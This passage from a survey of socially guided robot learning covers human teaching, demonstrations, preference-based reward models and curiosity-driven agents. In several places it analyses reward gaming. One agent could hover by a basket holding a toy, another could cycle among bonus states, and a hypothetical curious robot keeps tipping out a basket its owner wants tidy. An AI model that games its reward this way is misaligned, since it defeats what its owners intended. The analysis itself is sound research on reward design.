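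When a person names a state, as in "Look Leo, it's open", the program becomes more likely to create a task from the latest change, and it attaches the name to that task. The person can then use the name to ask for the task later. Naming therefore helps the robot identify an outcome that matters to someone and recognize a request for it, two of the problems that exploration leaves unsolved.

Pointing at an object makes the robot more likely to attend to it. *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people* (Breazeal, 2009) describes a program that gives each object a weighted score combining its appearance and movement, the robot's current goals, and social cues such as pointing and gaze. The robot attends to the object with the highest score, so a bright moving toy could in principle outscore the object someone is pointing at.

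People can also teach by rearranging things. If someone moves the box and the robot opens it again, the program has two tasks that differ only in location, and it can merge them. The person doesn't have to know about the merging.

In a separate experiment, Breazeal's group found that people can teach a robot a rule by moving objects, without giving any reward. Eighteen people taught the robot Leonardo secret rules about which coloured blocks it could use to build a figure. The program treated a block moved toward the robot as evidence that its colour and shape were allowed, and a block moved away as evidence that they weren't. Leonardo learned the rule in 33 of 36 sessions. But the researchers had programmed in the fact that the rules concerned colour and shape, as well as the meanings of the movements, which they had learned by watching people teach each other.

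Teachers also need to know what the robot has understood. Leonardo looks surprised when it creates a task, frowns in concentration when it practises, and looks happy or sad afterwards. Thomaz tested a similar set of signals with 18 people who taught the robot the names of three buttons and then had it turn them all on. They took 105 seconds on average when the robot used gaze, nods and shrugs, and 176 seconds when it didn't, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The signals helped most when things went wrong. Sessions with at least two errors averaged 112 seconds with the signals and 293 without. People could see when Leonardo was looking at the wrong button, and some of them taught it that button's name instead.

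### What "Good!" changes

If Leonardo is carrying out a task when someone says "Good!" or "No", the program uses the comment to adjust the policy for that task. Thomaz's update rule for tasks contains only the reward for reaching the goal, so it is unclear how much a comment affects the policy.

The program treats comments differently while the robot is exploring. A negative comment makes the robot try to reverse its last action. Praise still makes the robot look pleased, but it probably has no effect on learning, because no task is under way and there is no policy to adjust.

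Praise can act much like an extrinsic reward in this system because a person's judgement directly changes how the robot performs a task, but praise can't create a task. The robot can learn without praise, since the program creates each goal and computes its reward whether or not anyone comments.

Naming a state also affects the robot's rewards, but less directly. The person doesn't score anything, but the robot may end up with a task that gives it a reward of 1 for opening the box, a change it would otherwise have ignored.

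### Fifty actions with a slide-box

Thomaz and Breazeal illustrate the system with two sessions, one with Leonardo learning alone and one with a person helping. Both used a box that changes between red and green when the robot presses it. Sliding a hand to the right opens the lid if the box is green, and sliding it to the left closes the lid if the box is red. Leonardo could press, slide left, slide right or flip its hand, and it started with no knowledge of the box.

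In its first 50 actions on its own, the robot created and practised tasks for all four outcomes: open, closed, red and green. However, every task remained tied to the box's location, and the robot hadn't learned that it could turn the box green whether the lid was open or closed.

The person in the other session was not one of the researchers. They received a short introduction to the box and a list of phrases that Leonardo could understand. Leonardo created six tasks, five of them from changes that followed the person's suggestions. The person named four of the six.

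The greatest difference was how widely the robot could apply what it had learned. The person's suggestions led Leonardo to turn the box red with the lid open and with it closed, so it learned that the lid didn't matter. The person also moved the box, and Leonardo learned that its policies for turning the box red and for opening it didn't depend on location.

One session of each kind can't show how much of this was luck, but the sessions do show that the robot could find all four outcomes by itself in this very small world. Here the person mainly helped it learn more general versions of them.

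### Nine teachers

Thomaz and Cakmak report a larger comparison in *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots*. Nine people taught Leonardo about a puzzle box with a button, a slider and a switch. Some effects needed a sequence of actions. For example, the robot could open the lid by pressing the button until the light turned white and then moving the switch to the left.

The researchers showed the teachers how the box worked and asked them to make sure that Leonardo learned three things: turning the light blue, opening the lid and playing a song. They compared these sessions with others (12, judging from the reported statistics) in which the robot learned alone. They then tested the learned tasks in simulation, using five starting states for each goal.

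| Average result | Alone | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Actions before the robot first reached any of the three goals | 11.2 | 3.56 |
| Tasks in the final repertoire | 10.4 | 7.55 |
| Tasks for turning the light blue | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Tasks for opening the lid | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Starting states (out of five) from which the robot could open the lid | 0.58 | 1.56 |
| Actions needed to turn the light blue | 2.66 | 1.69 |

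When the robot learned alone, it typically acquired a task for each of the two outcomes that people later taught. But it learned about ten tasks in all, and nothing in its experience indicated that anyone wanted those two.

With a teacher, the robot learned fewer but more relevant tasks. Assuming no task counted toward both goals, the share of tasks about the blue light or the lid rose from about 18% to 41%. The robot also needed about one fewer action to turn the light blue and could open the lid from more starting states.

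Even so, a robot with a teacher could open the lid from only 31% of the starting states, up from 12%. None of the nine teachers concentrated on the song, the most complex of the three goals, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of guidance works for harder tasks. The teachers may have avoided the song because it was hard to teach, or run out of time or patience.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the table suggests, because Thomaz and Cakmak tested twelve differences and the table contains only the six that were significant. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in twelve on average, so guidance probably did have some effect. But under a strict correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by twelve, the only difference that remains significant is that the robot learned fewer things with a teacher.

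The teachers already knew how the box worked, so they could suggest the actions that led to a goal as well as convey their preferences. This probably explains much of the drop from 11.2 actions to 3.56. An owner who wants a result but doesn't know how to get it might help much less.

Praise may have contributed too. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), in *Experiments in socially guided exploration*, analysed video of people teaching the robot and found that teachers used positive and negative comments for subtly different purposes. The comparison with self-learning doesn't separate the effect of those comments from the effects of suggestions, names and pointing.

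Another experiment in Thomaz's thesis does isolate the effect of directing attention, though in a system that relies on human reward. People trained Sophie, a simulated cook, to bake a cake by giving it positive and negative scores. Some could also click on an object to direct Sophie's attention to it. With clicking, Sophie took an average of 368 actions to learn the task and failed 11.8 times, compared with 816 actions and 18.9 failures with scores alone. Pointing can add a lot to reward, but this result doesn't show how well it would work in place of reward.

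Leonardo's world was also unusually easy to learn about. Engineers had built detectors for colours, lids and locations, and each detected change could become a goal. A person might want most such changes on a puzzle box, but a robot with finer senses in a living room would detect thousands of changes that nobody cares about, such as a shadow moving across the rug. Real objects also don't come with a short list of possible actions. Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011) later combined curiosity with demonstrations in a system designed for continuous environments.

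### Focus now or breadth later

A robot with a smaller repertoire may be less useful when its owner wants something new. For instance, none of the teachers' three goals involved closing the lid, but a robot that explored alone might have learned to do it. Breazeal argues that exploring alone and being taught complement each other, because a teacher can later refine and build on what the robot found by itself.

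This is plausible, but the tests after the nine-teacher experiment covered only the goals the teachers had that day. A direct test would give both groups of robots a new goal and measure how quickly they learned it. The broader group would have more to build on, but the guided group's tasks might be easier to reuse because they were more general.

*Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz and Cakmak, shows more clearly what people add and what they leave out. It used a different robot, Junior, which was about 10 inches high and could poke an object with one arm or grasp it with both. Junior had to learn how its actions would affect five objects, including a box with a lid. The researchers first ran 756 systematic trials, placing the objects in various orientations at quarter-inch intervals. Then 14 people chose what to put in front of Junior, where to put it, and when to stop.

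People made better use of their trials. They usually placed objects where Junior could reach them, and they gave more examples for objects that could do more things. Rolling and opening were rare in the systematic data, but their share was about twice as large in the examples people gave. The lid opened only in one orientation and a narrow range of positions, and people tried many positions within that range and few outside it.

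When one person put a ball in front of the open bottom half of the box, Junior grabbed the ball and consistently dropped it inside, which the systematic trials didn't include. Thomaz and Cakmak estimate that finding this systematically would take about 67,000 trials with pairs of objects, of which about five would end with the ball in the box. A person can see at a glance that a ball fits in a container, which saves a lot of searching.

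But 29% of the people in the study never noticed that poking could tip over some of the objects, so they gave no examples of tipping. Most also didn't notice that Junior could grasp objects placed very close to it, because they put objects at what looked like a comfortable distance. The systematic trials covered both cases.

The researchers then trained programs to predict the effects of Junior's actions. Programs trained on everyone's examples predicted rolling and opening better than those trained on the systematic data, and lifting and moving about equally well. One person's examples usually weren't enough, although those from a few people gave results close to those of the full sets.

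This comparison shows the advantage of human choices over an exhaustive search, but Junior had no curiosity in either case. A curious robot that could place the objects itself might soon stop trying positions where nothing happened, which would reduce that advantage. It would still be unlikely to try putting a ball in front of a box.

Chu and Thomaz (2015), in *Exploring Affordances Using Human-Guidance and Self-Exploration*, tried to combine the strengths of both approaches with a larger robot and household objects such as a drawer and a lamp. Ten people moved the robot's arm to show it how to produce five effects. A program then used their first examples to choose where the robot should explore by itself. This took about 30 trials per effect, compared with 100 for a systematic search, and a larger share of the 30 succeeded. The systematic search also relied on human help, because an expert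 had chosen the hand's starting position and orientation.

The resulting trials clustered near the boundary between success and failure, where the robot can learn exactly what an action requires. Chu and Thomaz describe their results as initial, and they told people which effects to show. People at home would choose for themselves, and a robot that searched only near their examples could miss whatever they missed. If nobody had noticed that a box could tip over, for example, the robot would have little reason to look for the actions that tip it.

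## Demonstrations and comparisons for self-directed learners

Chu and Thomaz's robot explored only near the examples people gave it. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2013), in *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills*, describe a robot that also sets its own goals. Their method, SGIM-D (Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation by Demonstration), alternates between practising these goals and copying a teacher.

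### Goals chosen by learning progress

The robot is a simulated six-jointed arm holding a fishing rod. Each cast depends on 25 numbers, namely four positions for each joint and the duration of the movement. The robot observes where the float lands and has to learn which cast will reach any given spot. Every spot on the water is a possible goal, so the robot needs a way to decide what to practise.

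It decides by tracking its own progress. The program divides the water into regions and gives each attempt a competence score, γ. The score is 0 for a perfect cast and −1 for a cast that lands at least as far from the goal as the float was at the start. A region's interest is the recent change in competence there:

$$\text{interest} = \frac{\left|\sum_{\text{older half}}\gamma \;-\; \sum_{\text{newer half}}\gamma\right|}{\zeta}$$

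Here ζ is the number of recent attempts counted, and each sum covers half of them. If ζ is 10 and the robot scored −0.8 on each of the five older attempts and −0.4 on each of the five newer ones, the sums are −4 and −2, and the interest is 0.2. In a region the robot has mastered, it might score −0.1 every time, and in one it can't reach, it scores −1 every time. Both regions have an interest of 0. Because of the absolute value, a region also becomes interesting if the robot gets worse at it.

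The robot sets most of its goals in regions of high interest and some at random. It seeks progress in producing outcomes, whereas Hou's agent sought progress in predicting them.

A teacher demonstrates a cast after every 30 movements. The robot saves the landing spot as a possible goal and tries five small variations of the cast. It then spends 25 movements on its own goals, using everything it has learned.

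### The fishing-rod experiment

The human teacher was one of the researchers, who had no experience of fishing. He recorded 127 demonstrations by moving a real robot arm by hand while the simulated arm copied it. The robot received demonstrations from the parts of the water it had explored least. Each learner made 5,000 movements. After every 1,000, Nguyen and Oudeyer measured how close it could get to 358 test points spread over the reachable water.

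A robot that only watched demonstrations had the largest errors, partly because it couldn't reproduce the teacher's movements exactly. Random casts did better. Self-exploration without a teacher and imitation, in which the robot kept repeating the latest demonstration with small changes, had similar errors, both much smaller than those of random casts. SGIM-D had the smallest errors, half those of random casts and close to the limit set by noise in the arm's movements.

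Demonstrations helped because most random casts drop the float near one central spot, and reaching other places takes quite specific movements. The demonstrations also showed the robot where the float could land. In another test, the robot could choose goals from an area 10,000 times as large, almost all of it out of reach. When it explored on its own, it scattered its goals across the whole area and became less accurate. With demonstrations, it kept its goals near the reachable water and still learned to hit the test points precisely.

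Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011), in *Constraining the Size Growth of the Task Space*, found a similar pattern with only one demonstration every 150 movements. However, their teacher was a program that had already worked out the most reliable cast for each place, and few human teachers could match that.

### Which demonstrations help

The tests count every reachable spot equally, so they measure how broad the robot's repertoire is, not whether it learned what a particular person wanted. A teacher can also narrow what the robot practises. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2012), in *Properties for Efficient Demonstrations to a Socially Guided Intrinsically Motivated Learner*, split the human demonstrations in half and trained a robot on each half.

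One half of the demonstrations covered the part of the water that random casts seldom reach, and the robot did about as well with this half as with the full set. The other half covered the part where random casts often land, and with those demonstrations the robot did worse than with no teacher. It kept exploring around the easy casts and neglected the rest of the water.

The best demonstrations for a robot that should be able to do many things are therefore those that show what it is unlikely to discover on its own. A teacher who starts with easy examples out of kindness could leave the robot with a narrower repertoire, though this might not matter to an owner who only cares about the easy part of the water.

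Nguyen and Oudeyer also used earlier self-taught robots as teachers. The human's demonstrations helped more than random examples from these robots, although the learner could copy the robots' movements more exactly. The human had used the same simple movement each time and scaled it to reach different places, which made it easier for the learner to work out the casts in between. This result comes from one human teacher, and another might be less consistent.

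### Objects, actions and results

A demonstration contains several kinds of information, and a robot doesn't have to use all of them. *Exploiting social partners in robot learning* (Cakmak, DePalma and colleagues, 2010) compared four strategies that psychologists have identified in people and other animals.

| Strategy | What the learner uses | If Ada drops a teddy bear into the basket |
|---|---|---|
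| Stimulus enhancement | The object | The robot tries various actions on the bear |
| Emulation | The object and the result | The robot finds its own way to get the bear into the basket |
| Mimicking | The action | The robot makes the same arm movement, perhaps with a different toy |
| Imitation | The object, action and result | The robot drops the bear into the basket as Ada did |

In their experiments, a robot had to learn which combinations of object and action make a sound, while another robot acted as its partner. The simulation had 24 objects and 24 actions, or 576 combinations, and the learner could try only 28. The program gave each colour, size, shape and action setting a score between 0 and 1, and the learner chose whatever had the highest scores. Under stimulus enhancement, if the partner handled a green object, the score for green rose by 0.2 and the scores for other colours fell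 by 0.1.

Cakmak and colleagues then tested two of the strategies on physical robots, with four objects, 18 actions and eight tries. The partner made a sound in every demonstration. The last two columns give the average share of sound-making combinations that the learner recognized afterwards.

| Actions that can make a sound | Objects that can make a sound | Stimulus enhancement | Mimicking |
|---|---|---|---|
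| 9 of 18 | 2 of 4 | 70% | 100% |
| 9 of 18 | 1 of 4 | 86% | 60% |
| 1 of 18 | 2 of 4 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 of 18 | 1 of 4 | 20% | 100% |

Knowing the right object helps little when only one action in 18 works, because the robot still has to find that action, whereas a robot that knows the right action has only four objects to try it on. Each figure is an average of five runs, but the simulations, with 200 runs per condition, showed the same general pattern. Attending to objects helped most when the right objects were rare, and copying actions helped most when the right actions were rare.

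The best strategy also depended on the partner. Some simulated partners had a different goal and made a sound in only 20% of their demonstrations. With them, the learner did better if it ignored the silent demonstrations. Other partners usually showed the right object with the wrong action, or the right action on the wrong object. With these partners, the learner did better if it copied even the silent demonstrations, because they still contained useful hints. When sounds were common, a robot that only looked for novelty did about as well as one with a partner.

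Imitation worked well in all these worlds, but the learner experienced few failures, so it predicted sounds too often. When asked to make a sound, it still tended to choose a combination that worked. Self-exploration could supply the missing failures, which is one reason Cakmak and colleagues recommend combining it with social learning.

The learner in these experiments was given sound as the relevant result from the start, but a household robot would not be told which result matters. If Ada hums while she drops the bear into the basket, the robot could treat the humming, the bear's new position or the empty patch of rug as the result to reproduce.

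### Choosing whom to ask

A robot could also learn from experience which strategy to use. In *Strategic Robot Learner for Interactive Goal-Babbling*, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2013) gave a simulated arm three teachers and let it decide when to ask for a demonstration. The arm had to learn to throw a ball to different distances and heights, and to place it at different angles. One teacher was an expert at throwing. The other two were experts at placing, but the arm couldn't reproduce the movements of one of these two.

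In each episode, the robot could explore alone, mimic any teacher's movements, or emulate any teacher's results, for a total of seven options. It favoured the combinations of goal and option that had led to the most progress.

The robot learned to choose teachers suited to the task, and seldom asked the throwing expert about placing. It rarely mimicked the placing expert whose movements it couldn't reproduce, but it emulated that teacher's goals as often as the other placing expert's. So a teacher with a very different body can still be a useful source of goals. Over time, the robot explored alone more often and concentrated on placing, the harder skill. Its final errors were lower than those of robots that always explored alone or always copied one teacher.

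These teachers were sets of stored demonstrations, so the robot could ask for help without using up a person's time or patience. The robot also chose according to its own progress, and a teacher who helps it progress quickly may be teaching something the robot's owner doesn't need.

### A partner who only proposes goals

Emulation uses the result of a demonstration and ignores the movement, so the partner might not need to demonstrate. *Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) tested a partner that only names goals.

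Their learner is a simulated robot arm with five blocks. It describes each arrangement by 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether one block is above another or close to it. About 70,000 arrangements are physically possible. When the robot explores alone, it uses hindsight relabelling to learn from failed attempts, and it picks its goals from arrangements it has already seen, so it can't aim for a tower of five blocks until it has built one by accident.

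The partner has a map of the arrangements in which a link joins any two that differ by moving a single block. It also keeps a list of those the robot has reached. A social episode works as follows:

1. The partner proposes a familiar arrangement that is one move away from an unfamiliar one, such as a tower of three.
2. If the robot builds it, the partner proposes the unfamiliar neighbour, such as a tower of four.
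3. If the robot fails at the second goal, it stores the pair. It may then practise both goals in order during its solo episodes.

Akakzia and colleagues varied the share of episodes in which the robot had a social partner, and tested it on 11 groups of arrangements, including towers, pyramids and combinations of the two. The robot never discovered towers of four or five without a partner. It did significantly better with a partner in one episode out of 1,000, and with a partner in one out of 500 it discovered every group and learned to build them reliably. All the robots with a partner beat the solo robot's overall success rate by more than 30%.

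More social episodes made learning faster, but only up to a point. Robots with a partner in 5% or 20% of episodes learned faster than a robot with a partner in every episode. At 20%, the partner ran out of unfamiliar goals to propose about 30% of the way through training.

Practising the stored goals alone was essential when the partner rarely appeared. The robot struggled without this practice when only one episode in 500 was social. When 20% of episodes were social, it could still master the arrangements without solo practice, but it took longer.

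The proposals also helped with some arrangements that the robot had already found by itself. For example, it had built two separate towers of two but couldn't do so reliably until the partner led it there through an easier arrangement. Another version of the robot had no partner and chose familiar goals by learning progress, much as the fishing robot did. This version did better than choosing at random but still couldn't master everything, because measuring progress on familiar goals doesn't identify unfamiliar ones.

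Helping in one episode in 500 would still require 2,000 visits from a person over a million episodes. The partner was also a program with a complete map and a perfect record of what the robot had done. A person could easily suggest a taller tower, but would find it harder to choose the right stepping stone among thousands of arrangements. The robot understood every proposal immediately because the partner used the same 30 facts.

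This partner had no preferences either. It proposed arrangements slightly beyond the robot's current ability, so it taught the robot to build almost anything without indicating which arrangement anyone wanted. An owner could use the same method more selectively, and each proposal would then also be evidence about the intended task.

### Turning recordings into a reward

Proposing goals takes a person little effort, but the person has to be present. Recordings of people or other agents doing a task are often already available, though they may have gaps and leave out the actions. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025) describes MoE-GUIDE, which turns such recordings into an intrinsic reward.

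The method uses autoencoders, neural networks that squeeze an input into a few numbers and then try to rebuild it. Malomgré and Simoens train several autoencoders together on the recorded states, and another network decides how much each contributes to the result. They can rebuild states like those in the recordings accurately, but make larger errors on others. If L is the error for the agent's current state, the reward is

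$$r(L) = \begin{cases} 1 & L \le L_{\min} \\ e^{-s\,(L-L_{\min})/(L_{\max}-L_{\min})} & L_{\min} < L < L_{\max} \\ 0 & L \ge L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

apart from a scaling factor. The researchers choose the two limits and the steepness s. With limits of 0.01 and 0.1 and a steepness of 20, an error of 0.019 is a tenth of the way between the limits, so the reward is e⁻², or about 0.14.

Random network distillation rewards novelty. MoE-GUIDE does the reverse and pays the agent for states that resemble someone else's experience.

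Malomgré and Simoens tested the method on five simulated bodies that must move forward. The recordings contained every fifth state from one to ten demonstrations by skilled agents. The table gives average task scores over five training runs.

| Body | Demonstrator | Task reward only | Demonstration reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 360 | 101 | 321 | 330 |
| Hopper | 3,761 | 2,946 | 2,994 | 3,643 |
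| Walker | 5,414 | 4,201 | 4,841 | 4,776 |
| Half cheetah | 13,551 | 11,217 | −326 | 9,867 |
| Ant | 5,514 | 3,604 | 4,612 | 5,282 |

With the demonstration reward alone, the agent matched or beat one trained on the task reward for four of the five bodies, though it had a head start because the simulator first placed it in states from the recordings. It failed completely with the half cheetah. The autoencoders recognized the demonstrator's behaviour only near the starting position, so the agent stayed there.

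The researchers then used weaker demonstrators for three of the bodies. With both rewards, the agents beat their demonstrators in all three cases. The ant, for instance, scored 5,020 to its demonstrator's 4,443. With the demonstration reward alone, only the walker beat its demonstrator, by 4,558 to 4,150. The ant scored 3,865, and the half cheetah scored 5,275 to its demonstrator's 7,582. An agent rewarded only for resembling a demonstrator gains little by outperforming it, so most of the improvement probably came from the task reward.

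The demonstration reward was most useful when task rewards were rare. When agents earned points only at widely spaced checkpoints, the ant averaged 4 with the task reward alone, 531 with the demonstration reward alone, and 527 with both. Adding curiosity to the task reward left the ant's average at about zero. The demonstration reward alone also gave the walker and the half cheetah their highest averages, though the half cheetah's results varied widely between runs.

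The method suits these tasks because the recorded states include the body's speed, so an agent can earn the reward by running as the demonstrator did. Tidying is different because the robot has to pass through some states to reach others. Every recording of Ada tidying might show her beside the basket holding a toy. A robot could then earn the full reward by standing there with a toy and never putting it in the basket.

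Malomgré and Simoens describe this danger with a row of six states. The first three give a bonus of 1 each time the agent enters them, and the last gives a bonus of 1 plus a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that moves back and forth among the first three states forever collects a return of 100, while one that goes straight to the end collects about 13. This example contradicts their argument elsewhere in the paper that a bonus can't change the best policy if it depends only on the state. In general, such a bonus can change the best policy, because the policy determines which states the agent visits. They recommend gradually reducing the bonus to zero, which avoids the problem when there is also a task reward but otherwise would leave the agent with nothing to learn from.

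The choice of limits also matters. In one test with the ant, a lower limit of 0.006 led to an intrinsic reward of 920 and a task score of 4,139. A limit of 0.03 led to almost the same intrinsic reward, 917, but a task score of −1,813, because the agent earned the full reward in many states that didn't resemble the demonstrator's. The agent couldn't have distinguished these outcomes by intrinsic reward alone. Malomgré and Simoens note that an engineer can spot a bad limit by checking whether random behaviour also earns a high reward.

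### Learning a reward from comparisons

Some behaviour is easier to judge than to demonstrate. Few people could show a four-legged robot how to walk, but most could watch two short clips and say which walk looks better. A program learns from these choices by training a reward model, a network that predicts how people would score or rank behaviour.

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model gives each state a number, r̂, and the program adds up these numbers over each clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

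$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat{r}(s^i_t)$$

where R with the subscript i is the total for clip i. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Training then minimizes

$$-\big[\,y \log P(1 \succ 2) + (1-y)\log P(2 \succ 1)\,\big]$$

where y is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. A surprising choice therefore changes the model more. After many comparisons, the agent can use r̂ as a reward for behaviour that nobody has judged.

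The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, so the prediction stays the same if both rise by 100. The model can therefore learn from comparisons that one walk is better than another, but not whether either is good enough.

### Looking for skills that people prefer

To keep skill discovery away from dangerous skills, like those of the robot with the kitchen knife, Hussonnois and colleagues developed a method called Controlled Diversity with Preference. It repeats four steps:

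1. People compare clips of the agent's behaviour, and the program updates its reward model.
2. The program rescales the model's rewards to between 0 and 1 and marks every state above a chosen threshold as part of the preferred region.
3. Another network divides this region among a set of skills.
4. The agent explores, which produces new clips for people to compare.

During exploration, the reward for skill z in state s is

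$$r_z(s) = \hat{r}(s) - \log \rho_z(s) + \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

The first term is high in states that people prefer. The second rewards the agent more for visiting states it has rarely visited, where ρ measures how often it already visits a state. The last two terms are DIAYN's reward for making skills easy to tell apart. After exploring, the agent trains each skill to visit its own part of the preferred region.

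Designers can choose which features the skills should vary in, as Eysenbach's group did with the ant's position, but Hussonnois and colleagues point out that the resulting skills can differ in those features and still be undesirable. Comparisons let people express preferences that they might find hard to write down as features, and they require less work than full demonstrations. Hussonnois and colleagues report that, in a two-dimensional navigation task and several simulated bodies, their method directed exploration toward the preferred regions and found skills that were varied and desirable.

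With this method, people compare clips from regions that the current reward model already scores highly. This reduces the number of comparisons needed, because people judge less behaviour that is clearly bad, but it could reinforce early mistakes. If the agent hasn't yet visited a place that people would like, they can't judge clips of it, and the reward model has to extrapolate from other places. The novelty term reduces this risk by sending the agent to unfamiliar states.

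Comparisons also come too late to prevent some accidents. In this method, people judge clips of what the agent has already done, so a robot with a kitchen knife may have to do something dangerous before anyone can mark it as worse. This does no harm in a simulation, but a robot in a real kitchen would need other restrictions.

The preferred region can also be too coarse, because it contains individual states, while people often care about the order in which things happen. Ada may be equally happy with the toys on the rug or in the basket, but not with a robot that keeps moving them back and forth.

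### Does a learned reward count as external?

An agent with a reward model computes its own reward and can keep doing so when nobody is watching. The people who trained the model never gave it numerical rewards. Malomgré and Simoens therefore include preferences and demonstrations, along with unlabeled experience, among the signals for "reward-free" reinforcement learning. On this view, a reward is external if someone outside the agent has to supply it while the agent learns.

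The distinction also has a practical basis, because people find it hard to give consistent scores. Someone who gives a tidy room a 7 one day might give the same room a 6 the next. Choosing the tidier of two rooms is easier. If "learning without external reward" means that people don't have to write or assign rewards, then learning from comparisons meets that definition.

The opposing argument starts from the model's purpose, which Hussonnois and colleagues describe as reconstructing the internal reward function behind a person's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if someone prefers one clip to another 73% of the time, the clips' total rewards differ by about 1. With enough varied comparisons, the program could recover the person's rewards almost as if they had written them down, apart from a constant. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2012) note more broadly that many forms of socially guided learning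 can count as extrinsically driven.

Comparisons are guidance, because nobody supplies a numerical reward. But an agent that learns from them isn't learning from intrinsic motivation alone, since its reward would change if a particular person wanted a different outcome. The same is true of MoE-GUIDE when the recordings come from someone doing the intended task. In both cases, the program computes the reward, but people provide the information that makes it specific to one task.

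Suppose Ada and Ben each train their robot with Controlled Diversity with Preference. Both robots use the same formulas to reward unfamiliar states and distinct skills, and r̂ is the only part of the reward that contains information about the owner. After enough comparisons, r̂ should be higher for toys in the basket in Ada's house and for toys on the windowsill in Ben's.

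## Learning from people's reactions

Comparing clips or demonstrating a task takes effort, and Ada may not feel like doing either after work. But she will probably smile when a toy lands in the basket and wince when one lands in the fish tank, whether or not she means to teach the robot anything. A robot that could learn from these reactions would get guidance with almost no effort from her. But it would first have to watch her and then work out what her reactions mean.

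### Whether curiosity leads an agent to people

People are hard to predict and respond to what others do, so a curious agent might seek them out without any reward for being social. Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, tested this with a simulated infant in a room with two balls and a caregiver. The infant can turn, move around and swing its arms. The caregiver follows a fixed script, watching until the infant "points" (faces something with an arm held straight out for five time steps) and then starting a game. If the infant points at the caregiver, they play hide and seek. If it points at the pink ball, the caregiver rolls that ball to the infant, and if it points at the green ball, the caregiver keeps throwing that ball around the room.

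The infant received no extrinsic reward and no reward for social contact. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the infant started each game, averaged over three training runs.

| Intrinsic reward | Hide and seek | Rolling | Chasing | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Disagreement among ten predictive models | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
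| Novelty (random network distillation) | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Learning progress, first version | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| Learning progress, second version | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

Random movements started a game surprisingly often, but almost never the chasing game. Infants rewarded for novelty or disagreement played in about nine episodes out of ten and tried all three games. The infant rewarded for prediction error mostly chose the rolling game, then kept knocking the ball back and forth between its own arms. Its model never learned to predict the ball well, so the reward never ran out, much as with static on a television. Rewarding learning progress is meant to prevent this kind of fixation, and it did well in Hou's noisy worlds, but here one version started games less often than random movements did.

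In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues varied how often the caregiver responded to pointing, from 1% of episodes to 99%. Infants with an unresponsive caregiver mostly explored their own bodies. Those with a responsive caregiver became better at predicting the balls and the caregiver in difficult situations, and lost only a little accuracy in the situations the other infants had met.

### Seeking a response

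Doyle and colleagues conclude that basic social interaction can arise from curiosity, without a special social reward. Their experiment supports this. The infant learned that pointing makes interesting things happen, but it couldn't have learned to please the caregiver, because the caregiver has no preferences.

If the caregiver has preferences, curiosity could lead the agent to act against them. Suppose Ada says "thank you" the same way every time a toy goes into the basket, but when the robot tips the basket out, she might shout, laugh, or run over to save a vase. The robot soon learns to predict the thanks but keeps mispredicting her reaction to the mess. A robot rewarded for prediction error would keep tipping out the basket. A robot rewarded for learning progress might lose interest in both reactions, but it would have no reason to prefer the thanks.

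The robot needs some way to treat one reaction as better than another in order to prefer the thanks. An engineer can build that in, or the robot can learn it from examples or try to infer it while interacting with Ada.

### Smiles as a reward for exploring

Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, built in the assumption that smiles are good. They filmed five people who drove a simulated car around a maze for about 11 minutes each, with no instruction except to explore. Software measured how much each driver was smiling, and a neural network learned to predict the smile from the view of the road. A second network learned to steer by copying a human driver. The car then chose among five steering angles by combining the two:

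$$a^* = \arg\max_a \,[\,f(x,a) + w\,h(x,a)\,]$$

Here f is how strongly the copied driver favours angle a in view x, h is the predicted smile, and w is a weight set to 6.

| Steering method | Average time before a crash | Average area covered per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 seconds | 108 m² |
| Copying a driver | 52.9 seconds | 727 m² |
| Copying, plus a reward based on bodily stress responses | 87.6 seconds | 953 m² |
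| Copying, plus predicted smiles | 79.8 seconds | 1,059 m² |

With the smile reward, the car covered 46% more area per drive than with copying alone. But it drove 51% longer before crashing, so it covered slightly less area per second. The smile reward helped the car explore mainly by keeping it from hitting walls, possibly because drivers smile more when the road ahead is clear.

Once the network had learned to predict smiles, no driver had to be present. The reward also doesn't depend on where a particular owner wants the car to go, so it counts as intrinsic even though it came from human data. It contains a little information about what people in general enjoy, but none about the intended task.

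### Reading a face for what went well

To learn a task from people's facial expressions, a robot has to connect each expression to something that has just gone well or badly. To make that connection, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, first showed people a task whose rewards the researchers already knew. A simulated taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock, and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people watched it drive fairly poorly. The researchers paid them in proportion to the taxi's earnings so they would care about the result, but didn't ask them to teach the taxi anything.

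The researchers first checked whether the faces contained enough information to rank the game's three objects by reward. Six of the researchers tried to do this by watching the recordings next to a version of the game that hid what each object was. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one, and 0 on average for guessing. Reading the reactions was hard even for people. Five of the six did better than guessing, with scores from 0.10 to 0.57, but only the best result was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The sixth scored −0.18.

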